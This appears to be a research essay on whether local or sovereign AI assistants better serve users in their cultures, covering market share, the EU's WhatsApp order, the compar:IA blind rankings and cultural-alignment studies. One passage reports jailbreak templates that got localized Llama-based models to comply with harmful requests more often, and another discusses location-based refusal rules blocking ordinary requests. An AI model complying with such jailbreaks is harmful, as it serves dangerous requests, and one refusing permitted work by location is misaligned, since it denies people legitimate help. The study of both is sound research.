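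As they point out, a developer can claim that its model supports a language even if the model writes it badly. Their comparison also leaves out people who don't use any assistant. If American and Chinese models are all poor at Burmese, a Burmese speaker may use neither, and she won't be counted in any model's share of users.

Microsoft researchers estimated in late 2025 that countries whose main languages have little training data had about 20% fewer AI users than expected, after allowing for differences such as income. The comparison can't fully rule out other causes, because these countries often also have worse schools and more expensive internet access. But the estimate fits the common-sense idea that people don't use a tool that misunderstands them.

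In these countries, a good local assistant might mostly attract people who don't use AI yet. UlizaMama, for example, didn't have to persuade Kenyan mothers to give up ChatGPT. Reaching new users is a better opportunity for a small developer than competing for people who are already satisfied, and market share among current chatbot users would understate demand for a local assistant.

ChatGPT is already gaining users quickly in languages such as Burmese. If global models keep getting better at these languages, a local company may have only a few years to make its assistant the one people try first.

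### Phone plans and WhatsApp

An AI company can also gain users by having another company offer its assistant to customers. In July 2025 the Indian phone company Airtel began giving its customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an American AI search service. That October its rival Jio began offering some customers 18 months of Google's paid AI plan, which includes Gemini.

These offers resemble the paid trial of Bing more than a change of default, because a customer has to claim the plan and open the app. The assistants on offer are also American, so an Indian who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini because of a Jio plan learns nothing about Indus, Sarvam's app. Sarvam had to put people on a waiting list at launch, so it could hardly have offered Indus to every customer of a national phone network.

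A bundle can make a rival assistant look better than it will be once the offer ends. For 18 months, Jio customers compare Google's paid plan with whatever version of ChatGPT they have, which for most Indians is a free one. The first of these plans run out in 2027. It will then be useful to compare how many of these customers still open the free version of Gemini a few months later with how many similar customers do at phone companies that offered no AI plan.

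Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has gone further and shut its rivals out. WhatsApp users could once chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke in the app, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants, and it took effect on January 15, 2026, leaving only Meta AI. In March Meta let the others back in for a fee, which the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called "not economically sustainable for competitors", Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

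On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because smaller companies might be gone by the time it reached a decision, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It had used this emergency power only once before under its current rules. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

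Meta said it would appeal, and told the Associated Press that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free that many European businesses pay for. The complaint is fair when applied to OpenAI, which can afford to pay and can easily reach people without WhatsApp, but less convincing when applied to a startup whose users have never installed its app.

Meta also argued that rival assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that they strained its systems. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law, and the dispute provides no count of how many people stopped using an assistant when it disappeared from WhatsApp. If most ChatGPT users moved to ChatGPT's own app while most users of smaller assistants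 switched to Meta AI, such a count would show how much more the smaller companies depend on someone else's platform.

The Commission can protect access only in Europe. In a country outside Europe where most people talk online through WhatsApp, a local developer may have no cheaper way to offer them a trial of its assistant, and it has to accept whatever terms Meta sets.

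## Whether people prefer local models when the names are hidden

ChatGPT's lead over local assistants could come from its answers, its name or how it reaches people. A blind comparison removes the influence of its name and distribution. If French people mostly preferred Mistral's unlabelled answers to OpenAI's, ChatGPT's market share would be a poor guide to which answers people like. A preference for OpenAI's answers would make ChatGPT's popularity look better deserved.

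Supporters of group representation should care most about questions on which cultures differ. It would hardly matter to them if the local model lost on tax forms, but if it lost on weddings, they would have to explain why local training hadn't produced answers that local people liked. They could reply that people have got used to foreign answers. Neither result would affect their argument about depending on a foreign supplier.

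We can't infer the market share a model deserves from its share of votes. If a model wins 60% of votes, a supporter of individual choice would point out that the other 40% may come from people who would be better off with its rival. But it may also be that everyone prefers the winner's answer six times out of ten, in which case they might all sensibly choose the same assistant.

### How compar:IA turns votes into a ranking

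The French culture ministry and the state's digital directorate have run a public site for comparing AI models, compar:IA, since October 2024. Visitors type any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. They can continue the conversation before voting, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By February 7, 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team behind the site.

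The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score whole models instead of single answers. Beating a strong model raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, so a model isn't penalized for happening to face strong opponents. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one, and a model with a 43-point lead wins about 56% of the time.

In the June 16, 2026 ranking of 112 models on compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, Mistral Medium, released in August 2025, came second with 1,146 points from 5,604 votes. Mistral Large, from December 2025, came third with 1,137 points from 4,368 votes. Anthropic's best model came sixth, and OpenAI's best came 18th.

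These ranks are less precise than they look. Within the site's margin of error, Mistral Medium could rank anywhere from first to ninth, and Mistral Large could rank as low as 14th. Small differences in score also produce large differences in rank. Only 75 points separated first place from 28th, so the top model would beat the 28th about 61% of the time.

The first ranking, in November 2025, put Mistral Medium at the top, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. The French school aivancity, which promotes its own ranking, objected that users' votes can't measure a model's quality. The site's operators largely agree, describing the ranking as a record of subjective preferences, not an official recommendation or a test of accuracy. The objection matters for choosing a model to check contracts, but much less for finding out which models French people like.

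### Bold text and long answers

A harder problem is that people may have liked the layout of Mistral's answers more than the content. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas (who works for compar:IA), Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes in which one model won. They measured the formatting, length and vocabulary of each answer as it stood when the person voted, and added the differences between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula.

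Answers with more bold text won more often. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. The odds were 17% higher for more varied vocabulary and 8% higher for greater length. These features tend to occur together, so the separate figures are approximate.

The site now adjusts its ranking for length and formatting by default, but users can turn the adjustment off. On July 27, 2026, this made an enormous difference to some models:

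| Model | Place by votes alone | Place after adjusting for style |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium, August 2025 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Mistral's win may not be due to formatting alone. A clear layout can be part of a good answer, and better models may organize their answers better. If so, adjusting for formatting also removes some of the difference in quality.

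If adjusting for formatting removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely with tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven such tests. The adjustment made the agreement slightly worse on all seven, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The broadest test didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their original or adjusted ranks are more accurate. An experiment that showed people the same answer with and without bold text would be much more informative.

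On the user-preference view, there is a good case for using the unadjusted ranking, since liking headings is a legitimate preference. The ranking offers weaker support for group representation, because bold text isn't distinctively French and OpenAI could quickly copy it.

Some evidence also suggests that layout matters less once people know more. Among people who voted after one exchange, more bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning, compared with 3% among those who had continued the conversation. Because people chose whether to continue, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, 89% of votes came after a single exchange, so most were based on little information.

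### Who votes and what they ask

Visitors to compar:IA don't need an account, and the site records nothing about their age, job or education. Termignon and colleagues think visitors are more interested in AI than most people. Many come through schools, and a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Visitors know that the site may publish what they write, so they tend to leave out confidential work. Some are testing the models rather than trying to get something done.

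Not every vote is completely blind. In 19% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, visitors had picked the two models to compare, so they could guess which had written each answer even though they weren't told. The results may also be skewed against open models, which originally ran on the site without the background instructions that commercial models usually come with.

About 32% of questions concern science, technology or education. Another 5% fall under "culture and cultural geography", which presumably includes other countries' cultures as well as France's. Termignon and colleagues suspect that even this share is higher than it would be in daily life, because the site's publicity may encourage people to ask about French culture.

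The site doesn't publish separate rankings for everyday and cultural questions, but a rough calculation shows that cultural questions could have little effect on the overall ranking. Suppose a French model wins half its comparisons on ordinary questions and 70% on cultural ones. If 5% of questions are cultural, it wins 51% overall, which is worth about 7 points, the gap between first and second place in June. A model could therefore be far better than its rivals on French customs and gain only a place or two, so Mistral's high rank isn't evidence that it has such an advantage.

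Researchers have the votes and their topics, so they could rank the models on cultural questions alone. If Mistral Medium's 5,604 votes followed the same split, about 300 would concern culture. That would be enough to estimate its share of wins on those questions to within about 6 percentage points, so a home advantage of 20 points would be easy to detect.

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a worldwide site that ranks models in much the same way as compar:IA, mostly from votes in English. Zilinskas and colleagues compared how the two sites ranked 49 models and found a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with Arena's French-language ranking was 0.78 over 40 models. This is another hint that French people don't have very distinctive tastes in AI answers, since compar:IA should otherwise have matched the French ranking noticeably better than the general one.

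OpenAI's low place in the unadjusted French ranking isn't unique to France either. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reports that in the first week of November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena, while OpenAI's models did better on standard tests than in people's votes. Those models are newer than the ones in the summer's French rankings. So is Mistral's Large 4, released in October, which made France the third-ranked country for the power of its AI models, according to Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*. The summer's results therefore can't show how Large 4 would do against Gemini 4 Carbon.

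The blind rankings make it hard to blame Mistral's small audience in France on the quality of its answers. Its model topped the first ranking only two months after Médiamétrie's count showed its assistant far behind ChatGPT. Even in 28th place, its rank after adjustment, the model would probably win about four in ten comparisons with the best model. However, compar:IA tests models without web access or the other features of a full assistant, so its rankings don't reflect ChatGPT's search, voice or memory, which may be good reasons to stay with it.

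### Sovereign models judged at home

France is a favourable case for local models, because Mistral is a strong company and French has plenty of training data. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether home models have an advantage more generally, by giving ten models questions in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, two each from Mistral, Alibaba and South Korean companies, one from Thailand and one from Sweden.

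The researchers measured cultural understanding in three ways. The models answered 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Native speakers who didn't know which model was which then rated two kinds of output from 1 to 5: answers to questions about local customs and continuations of a well-known national novel. The table compares the strongest home model with GPT-4o. The Swedish model counts as the home model for Norwegian because its makers built it for the Nordic languages.

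| Language and home model | Exam questions: home, GPT-4o | Cultural fit of answers: home, GPT-4o | Cultural fit of stories: home, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Mistral 123B | 95%, 98% | 4.8, 4.9 | 5.0, 5.0 |
| Chinese, Qwen2 72B | 85%, 82% | 3.8, 4.2 | 4.0, 4.5 |
| Korean, HyperClovaX | 72%, 88% | 4.3, 4.8 | 4.7, 4.3 |
| Thai, Typhoon 8B | 46%, 73% | 3.0, 4.0 | 3.0, 4.0 |
| Norwegian, Nordic-Llama3 8B | 61%, 95% | 1.8, 5.0 | 1.5, 4.5 |

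The local model beat GPT-4o only twice, and neither win is very convincing. One was on Chinese questions from C-Eval, a test Alibaba uses to measure its own models, and a Qwen model a tenth the size of the winner got the same score. GPT-4o scored higher when Chinese speakers rated written answers. The other win was in Korean, where HyperClovaX beat GPT-4o on stories by a third of a point. The scores suggest there were three raters, so the gap could be one extra point from one person.

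All of the human scores are fragile because they come from only 15 raters across six languages. The raters had at least an undergraduate education, and their agreement was only fair to moderate. The Thai and Norwegian results are lopsided enough to hold despite these limits, but they compare small models with a much larger one, so they are better evidence of what a small budget can achieve than of whether local training works.

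Comparing models of similar size is fairer, and the results are mixed. In Korean, HyperClovaX got 72% of the exam questions right, against 57% for Mistral's large model and 56% for Alibaba's. LG's small Exaone model also beat the small foreign models, and Korean raters gave its answers 4.0 for cultural fit, compared with 3.4 for the best of those models. So Korean training seems to have helped with Korean culture.

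Thai training mainly improved fluency. The Thai company SCBX built Typhoon on Meta's Llama 3, and raters gave Typhoon's answers 3.0 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama 3's. But Typhoon scored lower on cultural fit, 3.0 to Llama 3's 3.5, and slightly lower on the exam. Sarvam-M similarly lost accuracy on Indian etiquette after further training in India. A Thai user might reasonably prefer Typhoon because its Thai is readable, but that preference would have little to do with Thai values.

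Chae and colleagues also tested safety, which would not come up when people compare two answers about weddings. They wrote ten harmful requests, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, and put each into 75 templates designed to trick a model into complying. Llama 3 complied with 16% of the 750 prompts. Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, both built on Llama 3, complied two to three times as often. Further training on local text had apparently weakened Meta's safeguards.

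All of these models date from 2024, so the study shows the risks of low-cost localization but doesn't establish how well today's local models perform. It included no Indian model. Sarvam could fill that gap by asking speakers of Tamil, Marathi and Hindi to compare unlabelled answers from its 105B model and a current global model, and reporting the results for everyday and cultural questions separately.

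### Putting the names back

When French users can see who made an assistant, they may choose Mistral's because they expect it to write better French, because they want to support a French company, or because they trust French courts to protect their data. Only the first reason is a belief about the answers, and users could correct it by comparing assistants. The other two could still be good reasons after years of use.

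Macron urged people to download Mistral's assistant, and Worldcrunch reported more than a million mobile downloads in early 2025. But the app was also new and free, and there was no control group, so we can't tell how many of those people would have installed it if it had come from another country.

An experiment on national labels has to change only the name on the service. Open models make this possible without deceiving anyone, because a French company and an American one can both run the same model. Researchers could offer people a month of either service and add a random amount of money to the American offer. If half of them took the French service when the American one came with €3, nationality would be worth about €3 a month to the typical participant. Asking people how much they trust each service would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether they would give up money to use the French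 one.

The compar:IA site could run a simpler version by showing the models' names to a random half of visitors before they vote. If Mistral won 50% of comparisons with the names hidden and 53% with them visible, the three-point difference would be the effect of showing the names. Detecting a difference that small would take about 4,400 votes in each group. The site has averaged roughly 15,000 votes a month, so it would need less than three weeks if it used every comparison for this purpose. But the result would combine the effects of nationality and fame, since "ChatGPT" is much better known than "Mistral".

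### A trial with both assistants

People vote on two answers in a minute or two, but they live with an assistant's mistakes, tone and memory for months. The best way to find out which assistant they would choose is to have them use both for several weeks and then pick one, as in the paid trial of Bing.

In France, researchers could recruit 1,200 regular ChatGPT users and give them six weeks with a Mistral model and an OpenAI model. Both models would need the same app, search tools and memory, or the trial would again compare products rather than models. Half the participants would see the makers' names and half would see only "A" and "B". At the end, everyone would choose one assistant to use free for six months, and the researchers would check three months later which one people were using.

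If 40% kept the Mistral model without knowing its name, poor answers couldn't be the main reason Mistral's assistant has so few users in France. If 50% kept it when they could see the name, the label would have added 10 percentage points, more than the margin of error of about 6 points for groups of this size. If hardly anyone kept it in either group, supporters of user preference would have much better evidence than ChatGPT's visitor numbers.

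The researchers should also let participants keep both assistants and record which one they use for each task. Some might use the American model for spreadsheets and the French one for a letter to the town hall, which a forced choice between the two would not show.

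## Whether people who share a culture want the same answers

A ranking of models by French votes treats the French as one body of voters. Group representation requires a stronger assumption, because giving a group a guaranteed weight helps its members only if they want roughly the same answers, or at least agree with one another more than with outsiders.

### Variation between and within countries

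Suppose people in two countries rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight parents' wishes should get in advice about a job abroad. In country A, a quarter of people answer 2, a quarter 4, a quarter 6 and a quarter 8. In country B, the quarters answer 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average is 5 in country A and 7 in country B, so the countries differ.

Statisticians split the total variation into two parts. The variation between countries, which is the average squared distance from each country's mean to the overall mean of 6, is 1. The variation within countries, which is the average squared distance from each person to their country's mean, is 5. The total variation is therefore 6, and country accounts for a sixth of it, or about 17%.

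That share is also the most a developer can gain by adapting answers to each country. If everyone gets an answer set at 6, the average squared error is 6. Setting answers at 5 in A and 7 in B lowers it to 5, and only adapting to individuals would remove the rest. Two people from the same country are 2.5 points apart on average, and two from different countries are 3 points apart, so people agree only slightly more with compatriots than with foreigners.

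The invented 17% is close to some real figures. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used a 2023–24 survey of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the same questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models and scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's. For most models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation in these scores, with extremes of 7% and 28%. Fifteen social traits, including education, income, religion and age, together explained about as much as country. Country and all the traits combined explained at most 43%.

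These scores measure how closely each person agrees with a model, so they are only a rough guide to how far people from the same country agree with each other. Two Danes can get the same score if one gives much more religious answers than the model and the other gives much less religious ones.

The result also depends on which questions are asked. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which also covers topics like adoption by same-sex couples and European unification. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. A Pole and a Dane might care equally about tradition but disagree about whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt.

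### PRISM

A better test is to let people choose among AI answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, did this in late 2023 with 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. They asked each worker to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to the worker and two on something controversial where the worker lived. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The worker rated each answer on a slider and continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers at every turn. The 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 sets of rated answers.

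Model rankings varied by region, but chance may explain much of the variation. Compared with the overall ranking, one small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings.

Disagreement within one country was easier to see. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ratings also differed among people who asked nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked the models some version of "Does God exist?"

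PRISM is poorly suited to measuring how much country matters beyond individual differences. Britain and the United States supplied at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for the other 33 countries where the researchers recruited, an average of fewer than 30 per country. Participants also wrote their own questions, so if Kenyans rated a model lower than Germans did, they may have asked it harder questions.

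Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from individuals rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same answer to the same question two scores 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers searched for such cases, so the count doesn't measure how common they are. But in a calculation like the one above, every careless rating counts as variation within a country, which makes compatriots look more divided than they are.

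### Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by researchers at Meta. They first surveyed 15,000 people, with 3,000 chosen to represent each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with a difficult conversation, from a shared set of 60.

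The researchers deliberately made the answers differ, in most sets along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from worldwide surveys. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression (individual autonomy, tolerance). For each request, people chose among an answer from each end of a scale, a balanced answer and the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer comfort through faith, and another might say that healing takes time.

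Preferences varied widely within all five countries, but the two scales didn't explain differences between countries. Inglehart and Welzel had found large national differences on the same scales. Zhang and colleagues suspect the results differ because the original surveys covered God, abortion and national pride, while their own study used requests for things like productivity tips. This fits the European finding that country matters more for some kinds of question than for others.

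Two features of the analysis make the result less clear-cut. The main comparison leaves out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, and countries differed a lot in how often that happened:

| Country | How often people chose the ordinary Llama answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Picking at random from four answers would give 25%. The gap between Americans and Indians is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. It could reflect values, because the Llama answers mostly leaned towards self-expression, or it could reflect how well the answers were translated. Either way, the main comparison leaves out this difference between countries.

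The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. If the two scales were equally common, each participant saw about seven requests on each, and the average American's score on a scale comes from only about three of them. Someone who picked at random three times would score near one extreme or the other about 30% of the time. So part of the spread within countries is due to chance, though this should largely cancel out in a comparison of national averages.

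Zhang and colleagues next collected the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared requests, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers can therefore compare an Indian annotator's choices with those of another Indian and an Italian on the same request, and then check how much her own earlier choices improve predictions of what she will choose.

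### Why ordinary answers hide disagreement

Raters usually compare several answers from one model to the same question, and Zhang and colleagues found that these answers are too similar to show how people's preferences differ. They tested 21 models on the survey's requests. In English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

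On average across models, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer. Drawing more answers is a poor remedy. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 attempts, which is more answers than anyone will compare carefully. Making the model's word choices more random didn't help much either, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

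The remedy is to generate the answers together, so that each answer makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. They told one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets of answers that included a traditional one from 15% to 60%, and a survival-oriented one from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether a model could learn a preference for either end of each scale from PRISM's questions. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely changed the model's behaviour. When the answers instead came from one model asked to vary them, the fine-tuned models beat the models they started from roughly 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that varied answers make a preference learnable. Because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, it doesn't show that the trained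 models satisfied real Brazilians or Indians.

This is an equally serious problem for group representation and individual choice. A developer can give Indian raters half the total weight, or train for the worst-off group as the max-min rule does, but if every answer about grief is secular, Indian raters who wanted a prayer can't express that through their ratings. A personal score learned from those ratings would miss the preference too.

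### What people in different cultures want from AI

People may also differ in whether they want an assistant to have their values at all. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, while value alignment averaged 54. The value alignment ratings nearly followed a bell curve, which suggests that about a third of people rated it below 43 and another third above 65.

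*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) argues that the way a culture understands the self and its surroundings shapes what people want AI to be, though it describes its findings as preliminary. If that is right, a model could know every local custom and still have the wrong manner or role for the people using it.

For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. They asked what people count as their culture and whether AI should depict it. Participants picked the three identities, out of 19, that mattered most when they thought about culture. "Religion or tradition" was the most common choice (48%), ahead of family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%).

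| Country | Religion or tradition | Nationality | Ethnicity or tribe | Area where I live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 60% | 27% | 70% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 68% | 42% | 74% | 35% |
| Japan | 43% | 30% | 46% | 53% |
| France | 40% | 43% | 17% | 10% |

A developer who builds one model for Nigeria has therefore chosen a unit that only about a quarter of Nigerians put among their top three. The leading category is also hard to use because it combines religion with tradition, so a secular Japanese person who loves local festivals might tick the same box as a devout Nigerian. People who see religion as central to their culture also don't necessarily want religious answers from a chatbot.

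Some participants said that parts of their culture should never appear in generative AI. The share ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people answered, and was almost as high in Italy and the United Arab Emirates. They mentioned prayers, sacred rituals and painful history. Across countries, participants also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result. Together with the PRISM ratings, this suggests that people care more about whether an assistant gets their culture right than whether it takes their culture's side.

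People in the same country also disagree about these limits. In Nigeria, 34% said some things should be off limits, 45% said nothing should be, and the rest weren't sure. Van Liemt and colleagues propose "cultural configuration files" that would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on where the user is. If a Nigerian file blocked requests for prayers, it would protect people who find machine-written prayers offensive, but the model would also refuse to help a pastor in Lagos draft one because of where he lives.

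### Whether surveys can measure a model's culture

Much of the evidence that models lean Western comes from giving them questionnaires written for people and checking which country's answers theirs resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether trivial changes in format alter the results. They gave five leading models 180 opinion questions, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers typically differed between countries by 0.114. Changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

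Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. When the model had to favour one country or the other, its choices were unequal. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. A forced choice might reveal a slight lean that a neutral option hides, but a lean that appears in only one format is weak evidence of a settled bias. Khan and colleagues don't dismiss such tests, but they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to break their own results.

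Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed up by separating the sources of error. They gave 12 models ten questions from the surveys behind Inglehart and Welzel's map of national values. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly, σ_prompt is how much they vary across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the models' average answers differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that noise exceeded the differences the survey is supposed to detect. Making the instructions warmer or blunter moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries.

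Because σ_culture compares models and not nations, the ratio can also be high when the models' answers are similar. All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. The results therefore support a general Western lean, but probably not a claim that a model is closer to Dutch values than Danish ones.

A newer method replaces questionnaires with concrete decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording changed models' questionnaire answers by 9.3% on average but their decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible options and counted how often each model chose a given side. Changing the model's role, the topic, the language or the randomness setting could shift scores by over 20% of the scale, but the models'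 ranking stayed much the same. Didenko and colleagues also note that only three of 14 earlier tests reported any measure of reliability.

A buyer who wants the more traditional of two models can use a stable ranking to choose between them. But the buyer can't tell from the ranking whether either model suits Poles, because that depends on the absolute scores, which shift.

Even perfectly stable scores could mislead, because a model can look well aligned by choosing answers near the middle of the scale, which are never very far from anyone's. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of most scales. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average agreement, and they were also the two models that Wightman and colleagues noticed tending to choose the midpoint. An assistant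 that scores well for this reason is of little help to a woman who asks whether her mother should move in with her.

### Who is lost in a national average

Country is a useful unit for questions whose right answer depends on shared institutions, such as inheritance law or school exams, and for public controversies where national debates differ. Traits such as education, income and religion can't simply replace it. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted their samples to give every country a similar mix of these traits, the differences between countries barely shrank. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with the models differed by 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria, more than between any two groups defined by a single social trait.

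Religion came next. Agreement was 0.05 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group. Wightman and colleagues think questions about gender equality and homosexuality may explain much of this. When a user wants advice on marriage, mourning or raising children, a developer might therefore learn more from her religion, if she volunteers it, than from her location. Age is less helpful, at least in Europe, because some models agreed more with the young and others with the old.

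Language mostly determines which answers a person can read, and treating it as a sign of her values is riskier. A student in Delhi who switches languages between two questions hasn't changed her values, but a model may answer her as if she had. Zhang and colleagues found that some models gave more traditional or survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised inclusivity in English but stressed in Hindi that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

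On everyday requests, preferences looked similar across the five countries but varied among people within them, so the individual is a better target for alignment than the country. A few of a person's earlier choices may predict what they want from a condolence message better than their country does. Researchers could test this on the 2,582 shared requests in Community Alignment by predicting each person's choices from their country, then from their age, gender and ethnicity, and then from their own earlier choices.

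Agreement with the models was highest in Sweden, so a developer that checked only national scores would see no problem there, even if Muslims in Sweden agreed with the models as little as Muslims across the survey did. Poorer and less educated people also agreed less with the models, as did people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. A max-min rule would protect these people only if the developer had listed them as a group.

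PRISM shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone in the American sample. When all 100 were white, the sample as a whole did slightly better than when the 100 were representative, but the non-white participants did worse. Van Liemt and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own national figures can "erase the diversity of minority groups" and create new stereotypes.

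## Whether people would set a cultural frame and models would follow it

If people could set their own cultural frame, a Muslim in Sweden could ask for the answers she wants without a developer first listing Muslims in Sweden as a group. But she would have to find and use the setting, and the model would have to apply what she writes sensibly. If most people never use the setting, they will get whatever default the company chose.

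### How often people change AI settings

Many people already have something close to a cultural frame in ChatGPT's custom instructions. A user opens the settings, selects Personalization and types into a box, which holds up to 1,500 characters on the free plan, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Researchers have paid little attention to how people use this box, as *Offscript* (2025) points out. The nearest measured rates concern other settings:

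| What people did | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day | Before GPT-5, August 2025 | Under 1% |
| Paying "Plus" users who did the same | Before GPT-5, August 2025 | 7% |
| ChatGPT users who chose the older model GPT-4o on a given day | January 2026 | 0.1% |
| American study participants who had given ChatGPT their name in its settings | April–May 2025 | 63% |

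The first two figures come from a post by Sam Altman that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and before GPT-5 people had to select one themselves from a menu. GPT-5 could decide on its own when to reason, and the share of people using reasoning rose to 7% among free users and 24% among Plus users. Willison took this as a sign of how few people had used the menu. Some of the increase may have come from people asking for reasoning because GPT-5 had just come out, but the change of default probably caused most of it.

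The GPT-4o figure, from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, understates how willing people are to choose a model, because only paying users could select GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Daily rates would also undercount people who use a cultural frame, since a person might set one once and keep it for years.

The last figure, from *Personalization in Practice*, is much more encouraging. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same 13 questions to their own accounts and send back the answers. Of the ChatGPT users, 251 had supplied their name. The participants were paid and had been told to turn personalization on, so they may have been more familiar with the settings than most people. Supplying a name also takes less thought than explaining how one's family arranges a wedding.

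In a separate survey by the same team, 1,200 Americans wrote instructions telling a chatbot what it should and shouldn't personalize. Only 14 mentioned demographic traits, and many of the instructions were too vague to help, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". People had clearer views about particular questions. When the researchers asked about 60 specific questions, 66% wanted a personalized answer about what to cook for dinner, but only 21% did for a piece of computer code. For relationship questions, where a cultural frame would matter most, the figure was 49%.

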